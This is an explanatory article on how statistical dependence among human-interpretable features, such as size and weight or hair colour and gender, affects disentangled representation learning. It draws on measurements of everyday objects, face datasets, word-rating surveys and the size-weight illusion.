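# Statistical dependence among human-interpretable features and what it does to disentangled representations

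## What are dependent features, and what is a disentangled representation?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make models represent each human-interpretable property of the data separately. A model trained on records of household objects, for instance, would use one number for size, another for weight and another for colour. Many of the field's methods assume that such properties vary independently in the data, but size and weight do not, since most big objects are heavy. This section defines the terms from probability and machine learning needed to describe the effects of this mismatch, and uses size and weight to illustrate nearly all of them.

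### Features and dependence

A feature is a property that people can name and judge, such as size, weight, age or colour. A factor of variation is a feature that is one of the true variables that generated a dataset. Someone who draws shapes by computer, choosing a size and a colour for each, knows the factors of variation exactly. The factors behind a collection of photographs are unknown, so the collector has to use features that people can judge and hope that these match the factors.

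The joint distribution of several features gives the probability of every combination of their values. Two features are independent when each joint probability is the product of the separate ones, p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b), so that learning one feature doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are statistically dependent when this product rule fails. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) write the field's usual assumption as a product over all the factors of variation, but they generally expect the rule to fail in real datasets. Their example is foot length and body height, for which the rule would require a dataset with as many short people with small feet as tall people with small feet.

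Suppose that half of all objects count as big, half count as heavy, and the two judgements agree for 90% of objects. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) The joint distribution is then:

| | Heavy | Not heavy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Not big | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under independence every cell would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

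Correlation measures the linear part of the dependence, on a scale from −1 to 1. If we write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.8.

Mutual information measures dependence of any shape, here in bits. Take each cell, divide its probability by the value it would have under independence, take the logarithm to base 2, and average the results using the cell probabilities as weights:

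I = 0.90 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.10 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. If judgements of whether an object is big and whether it is heavy agree 90% of the time, learning that it is big removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty about whether it is heavy. The 90% agreement is less informative than it may look because two coin flips would already agree half the time.

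Two yes-or-no features are independent if their correlation is zero, but other features can be uncorrelated and still dependent. For example, a room might be cold, mild or hot equally often (coded as −1, 0 and 1), and uncomfortable whenever it is cold or hot. The correlation between temperature and discomfort is zero because the two extremes cancel. Yet temperature completely determines discomfort, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. Mutual information is the safer measure of dependence because it is zero only when the features are independent.

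The support is the set of value combinations that can occur, however rarely. All four combinations occur in the table, but only the two rare ones distinguish "big" from "heavy": a beach ball is big and light, and a lead fishing weight is small and heavy. If those two combinations had probability 0 instead of 0.05 each, and the other two had probability 0.5 each, the correlation would be 1 and no amount of data could distinguish the two features.

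Support can also help decide which features should count as separate. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) consider how to describe the position of a ball on a field. Either two straight-line coordinates or a distance from the centre and an angle would fix the position. They prefer the straight-line coordinates because every combination of their values can in principle occur, whereas on a rectangular field the greatest distances from the centre occur only at the angles that point to the corners. This criterion does not require the features to be independent. Hair length and gender, their other example, are clearly distinct concepts even though they often depend on each other statistically.

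### Where dependence comes from

One feature may cause the other. A bigger suitcase tends to be a heavier one, because people pack more into it.

A common cause can also link two features when neither affects the other. Träuble and colleagues name age and sex as possible common causes of foot length and body height. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they carry no information about each other once the third is known. A common cause could produce the big/heavy table exactly. Suppose half of all objects are furniture and half are cutlery. Each piece of furniture is big with probability 0.947 and, independently, heavy with probability 0.947. For cutlery, both probabilities are 0.053, again independently. Size and weight are then conditionally independent given the kind of object, but across all objects the cells of the table are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

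Sample selection produces dependence in a less obvious way. Suppose that size and weight are independent among all the bags at an airport, with a quarter of the bags in each combination of big or small and heavy or light. A special desk takes every bag that is big, heavy or both, and no others. Each of the three remaining combinations makes up a third of the desk's bags, so the correlation between size and weight there is −0.5, and every small bag is heavy. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give the example of a burglar alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary much less likely. Datasets are often selected in a similar way, because somebody decided what to photograph and what to keep.

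Finally, two features may be dependent by definition. Weight, in the everyday sense, is volume times density, so the logarithm of weight is the logarithm of volume plus the logarithm of density. Volume and weight are therefore dependent even if volume and density are independent. In that case, the correlation between log volume and log weight is 0.71 if log volume and log density have the same standard deviation, and 0.95 if log volume's is three times as large. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, but the definition doesn't determine which two a model should use.

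We can't tell from the table alone which of these origins produced the dependence, and the origin affects what "separating" two features could mean. If height and foot length share a common cause, one can imagine changing foot length while height stays the same. If the features are related by definition, changing an object's size at constant weight also changes its density. Much of the theory excludes such cases from the start. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) states that no attribute has a causal effect on another, and treats this as a standard assumption of the field that must strictly hold. The assumption allows common causes but excludes cases like the suitcase.

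### Encoders, decoders and latents

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, or representation. Each number in the code is a latent. The decoder computes an approximate copy of the input from the code. Because the code is much shorter than the input, the copy can be accurate only if the latents capture the main ways in which the inputs differ.

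Most of these methods build on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder maps each input to a small cloud of plausible codes, with a centre and a spread for each latent. During training, the decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn at random from this cloud. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error and a penalty for clouds that stray from a fixed reference distribution, the prior. In an ordinary autoencoder, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the codes can fall into isolated clusters, and decoding a point from the empty space between them produces meaningless output. Keeping the clouds near the prior fills these gaps, so that one can draw a new code and decode it into a believable example. The usual prior is a bell curve for each latent, independent of all the others,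 and this independence is assumed for convenience before anyone has looked at the data.

### What "disentangled" means

In the best-known informal definition, a representation is disentangled if a change in one latent corresponds to a change in one factor of variation and leaves the other factors unchanged. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) traces this definition to the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. Other work, such as *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), reverses the direction, so that a change in a single factor should alter only a few latents.

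Requiring each latent to affect only one feature is different from requiring each feature to affect only one latent. If a code has two latents that both record size and nothing else, changing either latent affects only size, so the code meets the first requirement. It fails the second because a change in size moves both latents. If a code instead has one latent that records the sum of size and weight, a change in size moves only that latent, but moving the latent changes some blend of the two features. Such a latent is entangled because it mixes two factors of variation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) observed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no single formal definition was widely accepted, and more have been proposed since.

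Disentanglement was linked to independence from early on. In a 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues wrote that different explanatory factors "tend to change independently of each other" in the data. The review also lists, among the assumptions useful for learning, that factors relate to each other through simple, typically linear dependencies. Of these two assumptions, later methods mainly turned independence into training objectives.

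### Why people wanted it

The most obvious advantage of a disentangled representation is that people can read it. If one latent represents size and another represents weight, a person can inspect an object's code and see what the model has encoded about it.

Such a code would also let a designer change one property at a time, such as enlarging an object without recolouring it. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) demonstrates this kind of control with a variational autoencoder that had ten latents and a strengthened penalty. The experimenters encoded an image, moved one latent across its range while holding the other nine fixed, and decoded the results. Five latents represented the factors behind the simple two-dimensional images, and the other five carried almost no information.

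Researchers also hoped that disentangled representations would transfer to new tasks and new data. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that a new task usually depends on only a few factors, so a learner that has already separated the factors could quickly pick out the relevant ones. However, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and could not confirm that more disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. They tested particular methods on simple images, so their result does not rule out the benefit in general, but it does mean that the benefit can't be assumed.

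Dependence among features can undermine attempts to make decisions fair. If sex had its own latent, a bank could leave that latent out of a lending decision. Träuble and colleagues give this kind of use as a reason to separate features even when they are dependent in the data. But the remaining latents can still carry information about sex. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a latent that records only the shape of a banana, which still carries information about colour because most bananas are yellow. By the same reasoning, a latent that records only height carries information about sex, however well the encoder separates the two.

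### One latent per feature, or independent latents?

The term "disentangled" has been used for two different requirements. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, treat the search for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation" as a single goal. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, note that researchers typically use the word to mean independence among the latents, while much of the work tacitly pursues the more ambitious goal of capturing the true factors. The difference is easy to miss in synthetic data, where the true factors are independent by construction.

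The objects in the big/heavy table can be encoded in at least two ways. One code has a latent for "big" and a latent for "heavy", which have the same correlation of 0.8 as the features. Another has a latent for "big" and a latent for "size and weight match". These two latents are exactly independent, since 90% of big objects match and so do 90% of small ones. The second code also loses no information, because size and match together determine whether an object is heavy. But switching the first latent while holding the second at "match" turns a small, light object into a big, heavy one, so the independent code has no latent that changes size alone.

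If each latent is a faithful copy of one feature, the latents are independent exactly when the features are. Latents therefore can't be both faithful and independent when the features are dependent. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) quantifies this trade-off for linear transformations of a code. The following figures come from applying its formulas to two features with a correlation of 0.8, starting from latents that capture both perfectly. With no restriction on how the latents relate, each can correlate at 1.0 with its own feature. If the latents must be uncorrelated with each other, the average correlation between each latent and its own feature is at most 0.89, and each latent in that best solution also correlates at 0.45 with the other feature. If instead each latent must be uncorrelated with the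 other feature, its correlation with its own feature is at most 0.6. For uncorrelated features, all three maximums would be 1.0.

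## Are the features people find meaningful dependent in real data?

The big/heavy table above used invented numbers, but real measurements of size and weight exist, mostly from psychology. In *Smaller = Denser, and the Brain Knows It*, Peters, Balzer and Shams (2015) measured everyday objects to find out how well people can guess the weight of something they have never lifted.

### Size, weight and density

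Peters and colleagues collected data on 195 man-made objects that a person can lift. They estimated the volumes of 43 home and office items, such as staplers, shoes and mugs, with a ruler and geometry. For another 124 household products, they took the dimensions and weights from online shops. They scanned the remaining 28 with a depth camera and computed each volume from the 3D model, with an average error of about a third of a percent. For comparison, they scanned 28 natural objects, such as fruit, vegetables and pine cones, and looked up 28 man-made objects too big to lift, such as furniture and vehicles.

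They then correlated log volume with log density. The table gives their correlations, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of objects in each set.

| Objects | Number | Correlation of log volume and log density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liftable, man-made, ruler | 43 | −0.47 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Liftable, man-made, online shops | 124 | −0.63 | −0.72 to −0.51 |
| Liftable, man-made, scanned | 28 | −0.79 | −0.90 to −0.59 |
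| All liftable man-made objects | 195 | −0.57 | −0.66 to −0.47 |
| Natural, scanned | 28 | −0.00 | −0.38 to 0.37 |
| Man-made, too big to lift | 28 | 0.04 | −0.34 to 0.41 |

Among the things we pick up and use, smaller ones tend to be denser. In the trend that Peters and colleagues fitted, an object with eight times the volume of another is about 3.2 times as heavy, whereas it would be eight times as heavy if their densities were equal.

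Measurement error may have inflated some of these correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the pattern. Density is weight divided by volume, so overestimating an object's volume means underestimating its density, and such errors alone can produce a negative correlation. However, the set with the most accurate volumes has the strongest correlation, and the unliftable objects have almost none, even though their dimensions came from the same kind of web page as those of the 124 household products.

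Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, reused these measurements to explain why the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. He left out the unliftable objects and kept the natural ones, leaving 223. The logarithms of their mass and volume roughly follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.67, which gives a mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − 0.67²), or about 0.43 bits. Knowing an object's volume reduces the standard deviation of its log mass by about a quarter.

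This dependence is clear but weaker than in the invented table. Suppose we call an object big if its volume is above the median and heavy if its weight is. For a bell curve with a correlation of 0.67, the two labels agree for ½ + arcsin(0.67)/π = 73% of objects, compared with 90% in the table. The mutual information between the labels is 0.16 bits instead of 0.53. About 13% of objects are big and light, and another 13% are small and heavy. A dataset of household objects would therefore contain many examples that distinguish size from weight, unless someone had filtered them out.

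### The same objects described by different features

Whether features are independent depends on which ones we choose. Volume and weight are dependent by definition, even if volume and density are independent. For volume and weight to be uncorrelated, density would have to fall so fast with size that big objects weighed no more than small ones on average.

If the near-zero correlation for the natural objects is accurate, a researcher who describes fruit and pine cones by volume and density can treat the two features as uncorrelated. The researcher couldn't do this with volume and weight, even though both pairs of features contain the same information.

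Neither description works for liftable man-made objects, but one can still construct a feature that is uncorrelated with volume. In Bays's sample, the best straight line for predicting log weight from log volume has a slope of 0.483, so log weight − 0.483 × log volume is uncorrelated with log volume. Under the bell curve, it is also independent of volume. This feature is the logarithm of the ratio of weight to roughly the square root of volume, and it measures how heavy an object is for its size by household standards. People do have an intuition for "heavy for its size", but few would think of dividing by a square root. If density didn't vary with size, the slope would be 1 and the feature would be the logarithm of density. The formula for the independent feature therefore depends on the collection of objects.

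### The same features in different objects

Volume and density are strongly correlated among staplers and mugs but hardly correlated among fruit or furniture, so asking whether two features are dependent makes little sense without specifying the objects.

Peters and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of the human body. The bigger an object is, the less weight a person can comfortably lift, so big objects meant to be lifted have to be made of lighter materials or contain more air. This is a little like the airport desk in the previous section, where a rule about which bags came to the desk made size and weight dependent. Liftability can't be the full explanation, because people can lift the natural objects too. It probably also matters that people designed the staplers but not the pine cones.

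The comparison sets are small, however. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of a correlation measured on n objects has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.2 for 28 objects. If the measured correlation is zero, the 95% interval, converted back to a correlation, runs from −0.37 to 0.37. The true correlation could therefore be 0.3 in either direction, so the data do not establish that volume and density are independent for fruit or for furniture. The data do show that the populations differ. The scanned man-made and scanned natural objects went through the same procedure in equal numbers, and their transformed correlations are about 3.8 standard errors apart.

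The correlation between size and weight also depends on the range of sizes sampled. *THINGSplus*, a set of ratings for 1,854 kinds of object, includes judgements of both size and heaviness. Its size scale runs from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier, according to *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*. Over such a range, volume varies far more than density. If log₁₀ volume and log₁₀ density were independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.4 (illustrative figures), log volume and log weight would correlate at 0.99. Size and weight would therefore seem to be practically the same feature in a sample from the whole range, but not in a sample of objects from a kitchen drawer.

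### Bodies and faces

The example of foot length and body height from Träuble and colleagues is easy to believe, since forensic investigators estimate height from footprints. They often use separate formulas for men and women, which suggests that taller people tend to have longer feet even among people of the same sex, and that the dependence isn't just a result of men being taller and having bigger feet.

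Face datasets are more important for machine learning, because researchers use them to test disentanglement on real photographs. CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide its 162,770 training images by hair colour and gender:

| | Women | Men |
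|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Men make up 42% of the images, so if being blond were independent of being male, there would be about 10,200 blond men. The actual number is about a seventh of that. Yet the correlation between the two features is only −0.31, because only 15% of the faces are blond. Even with no blond men at all, it would be just −0.36. When features are rare, a combination can be nearly absent even though the correlation is weak, so the counts are worth checking as well.

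All four combinations of gender and blond or non-blond hair occur in CelebA, so a model has some examples from which to learn that hair colour and gender are separate features. But blond men account for less than 1% of the images. The dependence also reflects who becomes a celebrity and who dyes their hair, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions in school photographs, for example.

### Features that people list

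Instruments can measure size and weight, but for features such as "has wings" or "is used for cutting", psychologists usually ask people. In a property-norming study, participants see the name of a concept, such as "zebra", and write down what they think is true of it. The researchers merge different wordings of the same feature and count how many participants gave it. The result is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, and two features are correlated if they tend to come up for the same concepts.

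Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, collected such lists for 638 concepts, with 30 participants per concept. They compared their norms with McRae and colleagues' older, widely used set, using the 415 concepts in both sets and counting only features that at least five participants gave. For the average concept, 23% of feature pairs were significantly correlated in the McRae norms and 24% in the CSLB norms. The mean correlation among these pairs was 0.26 in the McRae norms and 0.25 in the CSLB norms.

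These percentages cover pairs of features that people listed for the same concept. Such pairs are more likely to be correlated than two features drawn at random, so the percentages don't show that a quarter of all features are dependent. With around 600 concepts, even a correlation of 0.08 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it would be too weak to matter for many purposes. The averages for the two sets of norms are close, but the percentages for individual concepts correlate at only 0.35 across the 415 concepts.

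Still, much of the dependence is expected. Things with feathers usually have wings, lay eggs and build nests. Devereux and colleagues regard this regular co-occurrence as what makes birds a category, so, on this view, people have a word for "bird" because the features are dependent. This view also suggests that some of the dependence would disappear among birds alone, just as size and weight were independent within furniture and within cutlery in the earlier example. Some would certainly remain, since flightless birds differ from other birds in several ways at once.

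Processing the answers also creates some dependence. When a participant wrote "has a long neck", the CSLB software recorded both "has a long neck" and "has a neck". Every participant who mentions the long neck is therefore also counted for the neck, so the two features are dependent by definition. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, criticise this splitting for producing redundant features. In their own norms, 100 people each gave three one-word features for each of 260 line drawings, and a response like "long-necked" counted only as "neck".

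Lists also leave out features that seem too obvious to mention. Few people would write that a zebra has a neck or breathes. An object may therefore have features that its list omits, and the correlations partly reflect which features people think of together.

The correlations between features depend on which concepts are included, just as density depended on the choice of objects. In the McRae norms, the dandelion was the only flower, so features that all flowers share seemed unique to dandelions. The CSLB team added buttercups, daisies and other flowers. Such additions can change the correlations even if people's beliefs about dandelions stay the same. Antal and de Almeida point out that statistics of this kind are relative to the set of concepts, so their absolute values can shift when the set grows.

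### Ratings of words

Another way to find out how features relate is to ask people to rate words on scales. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people place words like "army" or "city" between pairs of opposites, such as soft–hard, fast–slow and beautiful–ugly. Osgood's group and many later researchers found that they could summarise ratings on dozens of scales with about three underlying dimensions: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive).

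*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares language models with a recent survey that repeated one of the classic studies. The survey's 1,750 respondents were roughly representative of the US population. The analysis covers 360 words on 32 scales, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

In a principal component analysis of the survey ratings, the first component is the weighted combination of scales that captures the most variation among the words. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the 32 scales were independent, each component would capture about 1/32 of the variance, so three would capture about 9%, or somewhat more because scales can correlate by chance in a sample of 360 words. The top three actually captured more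 than half.

The dependence in these studies is between scales that most people would consider different. The scales in the classic study were chosen to cover as much of the range of meaning as possible, and Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that were too similar to others, such as human–machine, which resembled natural–artificial.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) shows the components for 301 of the words and 28 scales. The largest component is most closely related to the scales bad–good and sick–healthy, with "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "graceful" and "peace" at the other. The second has "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which fits Potency, although the scales most closely related to it are passive–active and slow–fast. The third separates "tornado" and "puppies" from "chair" and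 "box". As examples of correlated scales, the paper notes that people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big.

Sensory and bodily features behave similarly. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms rate how strongly a word's meaning involves particular senses and parts of the body, such as the head or the arms. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) combined these ratings with word frequencies from a collection of English texts, calculated the mutual information between each pair of features, and found that the features were highly correlated. Because they weighted words by frequency, the result reflects the words people actually use, rather than giving rare words as much influence as common ones.

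### How a general impression can inflate correlations

Ratings, unlike measurements of weight or length, are subject to the halo effect. People who like something tend to rate it favourably on everything, including features they know little about. This could make ratings of "kind" and "beautiful" correlate in a survey even if kindness and beauty were unrelated.

A small model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two features are independent, each with variance 1, and each rating is the true value plus half of a general good/bad impression, which also has variance 1. The impression adds 0.25 to the variance of each rating and creates a covariance of 0.25 between them, so the ratings correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If people add the whole impression, the correlation is 0.5.

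Averaging ratings over many people reduces the correlation only if their impressions differ. Nearly everyone dislikes thieves, for example, and averaging does not remove a shared dislike. It can even make the correlation larger, because it reduces the random noise that obscures it. In the example with half the impression, suppose every rating also contains independent noise with variance 4. Two ratings from one person would then correlate at 0.05, but the averages over 24 people would correlate at 0.18.

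The large Evaluation component could come from a halo effect or from a real tendency for good qualities to occur together, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Subtracting the component from all the ratings wouldn't help, because it would remove the real differences between good and bad things along with the bias.

Still, two findings suggest that the halo effect doesn't explain all of the dependence. A single general impression would produce one large component, but the survey has at least two others, which concern strength and movement more than goodness. Volume and weight are also dependent, and they were measured with instruments, so their dependence doesn't come from people's impressions of the objects.

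Many of the ratings also rely on metaphor. People who rate "peace" as soft or hard are not judging how it feels to the touch, so a correlation between "soft" and "kind" across such words may mostly reflect how English speakers use the word "soft". To learn whether soft objects and kind people have anything in common, one would have to use only words to which the scale applies literally. For size and weight, this would mean having people rate physical objects and comparing the ratings with measurements.

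### Features that are close to independent

Some meaningful features are only weakly dependent on each other. The clearest example in this literature is grammatical number, whether a noun is singular or plural. Futrell and Hahn found that it was relatively uncorrelated with the sensorimotor features in their calculation. This makes sense because cats are furry whether one mentions one or several. The independence isn't perfect, since "peas" is more common than "pea" and people rarely mention more than one sun.

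They argue that this is why many languages express number with a separate ending. The word "cat" combines many correlated features, such as being furry and being a mammal, while the "-s" in "cats" adds a feature that varies almost independently of them. If they are right, grammar might be a good place to look for further examples, since a feature with its own ending or word is more likely to be roughly independent of other features. They also compared the features of verbs with those of their objects, as in "eat" and "apple", and found weaker correlations across the two words than within a word. Some correlation remains across words, since the object of "eat" is usually a food.

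Evaluation, Potency and Activity are uncorrelated because they are principal components, which are uncorrelated whatever the data. This doesn't show that the features people find meaningful are independent, and even uncorrelated features can be dependent. Finding that two scales people actually use, such as good–bad and strong–weak, are unrelated across a wide range of words would be better evidence.

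Manufactured goods probably provide plenty of independent pairs as well. A company that sells a suitcase in three sizes and four colours usually offers every combination, so colour and size are nearly independent in its catalogue, although they could be dependent among the suitcases people buy if buyers of large ones prefer black. Among fruit at a greengrocer's, however, the two are dependent, because a blue fruit is probably a blueberry and therefore small.

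## Do people think in separate features or in composites?

Size and weight tend to go together in everyday objects, so a person might think of them as two features or as one. "Small" can mean low volume alone, or low volume and everything that usually comes with it, including low weight. This matters for disentanglement because the usual goal of one latent per feature is based on the assumption that people find separate features easier to read than mixtures.

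### Two positions

The forum post *Confusing the metric for the meaning* argues that people often think in composite features, which each combine several correlated features into a single dimension. A principal component analysis of children's ages and heights would produce an "age and height" direction and a "tall for their age" direction, rather than separate directions for age and height. The post's author, who once considered this a flaw of the method, now suspects that people think in much the same way. Someone asked to imagine a ten-year-old will probably picture a child about 140 cm tall. "Cheap" can mean just a low price, or it can include the low quality and status that tend to come with it, and people mention exceptions separately, as in "cheap but high quality". People also seem to combine size and weight, since they are often surprised by how heavy a cube of tungsten (a very dense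 metal) is, even after being warned.

These are anecdotes, and the post calls its own idea "possibly trivial". The anecdotes also fit a different explanation, that people think of the features separately but expect them to go together. Someone who thought of size and weight this way would be just as surprised by the tungsten. And a speaker has to distinguish price from quality to call something "cheap but high quality".

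Träuble and colleagues take the opposite position. They accept that a model trained on real people may encode foot length and height in a single "size" latent, but point out that people can imagine either feature varying across its whole range while the other stays fixed. They think a good model should be able to do this too. They are also concerned that a single latent may fail on new data. If everyone in the training set has the same sex and a similar age, the latent builds in that group's relationship between foot length and height, which may not hold for other groups. Two separate latents would arguably still work.

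They offer no experiment showing that people can imagine this, although it is hard to doubt. Their claim is about what people can do, while the post's is about what people usually do, so both could be right. The post also warns that composites can mislead when a correlation is spurious, and that people sometimes need to isolate a single variable.

### The principal components of size and weight

The post's other argument is that composites are efficient. We can check this with the correlation of 0.67 between log volume and log mass among the objects in the previous section. Let v and m be the two logarithms after standardising, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each has variance 1. The principal components are then:

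- (v + m)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, or 83.5% of the total variance of 2
- (m − v)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, or 16.5% of the total

The first could be called "bigness" and the second "heavy for its size". If a code can hold only one number, bigness is the best choice, because it preserves 83.5% of the variance. Storing volume alone and predicting mass from it would preserve (1 + 0.67²)/2 = 72%.

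The advantage is less clear when two numbers can be stored. Storing size and weight separately at limited precision wastes the 0.43 bits of information they share. The two components avoid this waste, but so does storing volume together with the difference between the object's mass and the mass predicted from its volume. This second code has a pure size axis, so efficiency alone doesn't favour a "bigness" axis.

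Principal component analysis is also not good evidence for composites, because for two standardised features with any positive correlation, the components are always the sum and the difference. At a correlation of 0.1, "bigness" would still be the first component, although it would account for only 55% of the variance. The result also depends on whether the features are standardised. Without standardising, the first component for these objects would be log volume plus about 0.62 times log mass.

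### What people expect objects to weigh

Peters and colleagues also tested whether people know how weight changes with size. They showed 20 people pairs of unfamiliar objects of the same shape but different sizes, which the participants could not touch. The objects came in three sets of four: blue blobs, green figures and wooden-looking cubes. Within each set, the larger objects had 3.375, 8 and 27 times the volume of the smallest. The experimenters assigned the left-hand object a value of 10, and the participants gave a number for the right-hand one. Ten people judged its weight and the other ten judged its volume.

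The weight group gave ratios closer to 1 than the volume group did (p = 0.013), so people expected the smaller object to be denser. If they had assumed equal densities, the two groups should have given the same answers on average. The table compares their answers with the trend in real household objects. The last column shows what someone would answer if they assumed equal densities but underestimated differences in volume, as people generally do. It assumes that perceived volume grows roughly as true volume to the power of 0.704, a figure that *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all* (Peters, Ma and Shams, 2016) takes from earlier research.

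| True volume ratio | Weight ratio, real objects | Expected weight ratio, range over the three sets | Equal densities, misjudged volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.375 | 1.9 | 1.9–2.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.5–4.0 | 4.3 |
| 27 | 6.7 | 7.5–7.8 | 10.2 |

Peters and colleagues conclude that the brain has learned the quantitative relationship between size and weight. The match with real objects is close, but the last column suggests that misjudged volumes could explain much of it. The difference between the two groups is better evidence because both saw the same objects, though each group had only ten people.

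The experiment shows that people know about the dependence, and it gives some evidence against a single merged feature. If participants had treated "how big" and "how heavy" as the same question, the groups would have given the same answers. However, people who thought in terms of how big an object is and how heavy it is for its size could also have given these answers, since those two quantities together determine volume and weight.

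Many participants couldn't state the rule that their weight estimates followed. When the experimenters asked informally whether the two objects had the same density, they seemed confused. Some said it was equally likely that the objects had the same density, that the smaller one was denser, or that the larger one was denser.

### The size-weight illusion

If someone lifts two objects that weigh the same and look similar but differ in size, the smaller one feels heavier. This size-weight illusion persists even when the person knows the weights are equal.

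The illusion is puzzling because it seems to contradict Bayesian inference, the standard rule for combining prior expectations with new evidence. Suppose the signal from the hands indicates 500 g for both objects, but people expect the large one to weigh 700 g and the small one 300 g because of their sizes. If the signal and the expectation are equally reliable, the best estimates are halfway between them, at 600 g and 400 g. The large object should therefore feel heavier, but people report that the small one does.

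Bays explains the illusion with efficient coding, the idea that the nervous system represents common values more precisely than rare ones. When a large object is lighter than most objects of its size, weights below its own are rarer still at that size, so the nervous system represents them less precisely. A noisy signal from the hand is therefore compatible with a wider range of weights on the light side than on the heavy side, and the average of those weights is too low. For a small object that is heavier than usual for its size, the average is too high.

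In the model, the smallest difference in log mass that a person can detect is proportional to 1/p(m | v), where p(m | v) is the probability density of log mass m among objects of log volume v. The bias in perceived log mass is proportional to the slope of the square of this threshold. If p(m | v) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the squared threshold is proportional to exp((m − μ)²/s²). Its slope is positive above μ and negative below it, so objects that are heavy for their size feel heavier than they are, and light ones feel lighter. The illusion can arise even when the nervous system combines its information optimally.

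Bays fitted the model to data that Peters, Ma and Shams had collected from 30 people who lifted pairs of cubes. The cubes came in four volumes, and the two in a pair always had the same weight: 150, 350 or 550 g. On average, the smaller cube felt heavier in every pair.

He compared three codes using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

| Code | How it represents an object | Participants it fitted best |
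|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Volume separately, and mass with a precision that depends on how common it is at that volume | 16 of 30 |
| Joint | Mass with a precision that depends on how common the combination of mass and volume is | 11 of 30 |
| Factorised | Two independent components, each a mixture of mass and volume | 3 of 30 |

The factorised code most resembles the composites in the forum post, and it did worst. The conditional code has a separate axis for size, but its representation of weight depends on size. Bays notes that if log weight and log volume follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a simple way to implement this code is to record how far an object's log weight is from the value expected for its volume. This is the same kind of feature as "heavy for its size by household standards" in the previous section.

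The 16–11–3 split is weak evidence for any one coding scheme. The conditional and joint codes performed very similarly overall, all three codes predicted the illusion, and Bays says the results don't single out one of them. The fitted model also implied that people expect a far wider range of weights at each volume than the measured objects have, with a standard deviation of 3.22 log units compared with 0.361 for the objects.

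### A harder test of the models

A later experiment casts doubt on all of these codes. In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) pointed out that the earlier models had been tested only on a narrow range of objects, mostly pairs of equal weight. They gave 30 people 105 different pairs from a set of 15 cubes that varied in weight, volume and density. None of the Bayesian models they tried, including Bays's, could explain the results. His model predicted the average bias for each cube reasonably well, but it couldn't explain why a cube's perceived weight also depended on the other cube in the pair.

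Pisu and colleagues found that denser objects felt heavier across the whole set, and that the effect of density was about three times as large when the two weights were equal as when they were very different. People who try to judge weight alone therefore seem to mix in density, which makes their judgment a composite of a sort. At a given weight, a denser object is smaller, so perceived weight goes down as size goes up. This differs from a "big and heavy" composite, in which size and weight would contribute in the same direction.

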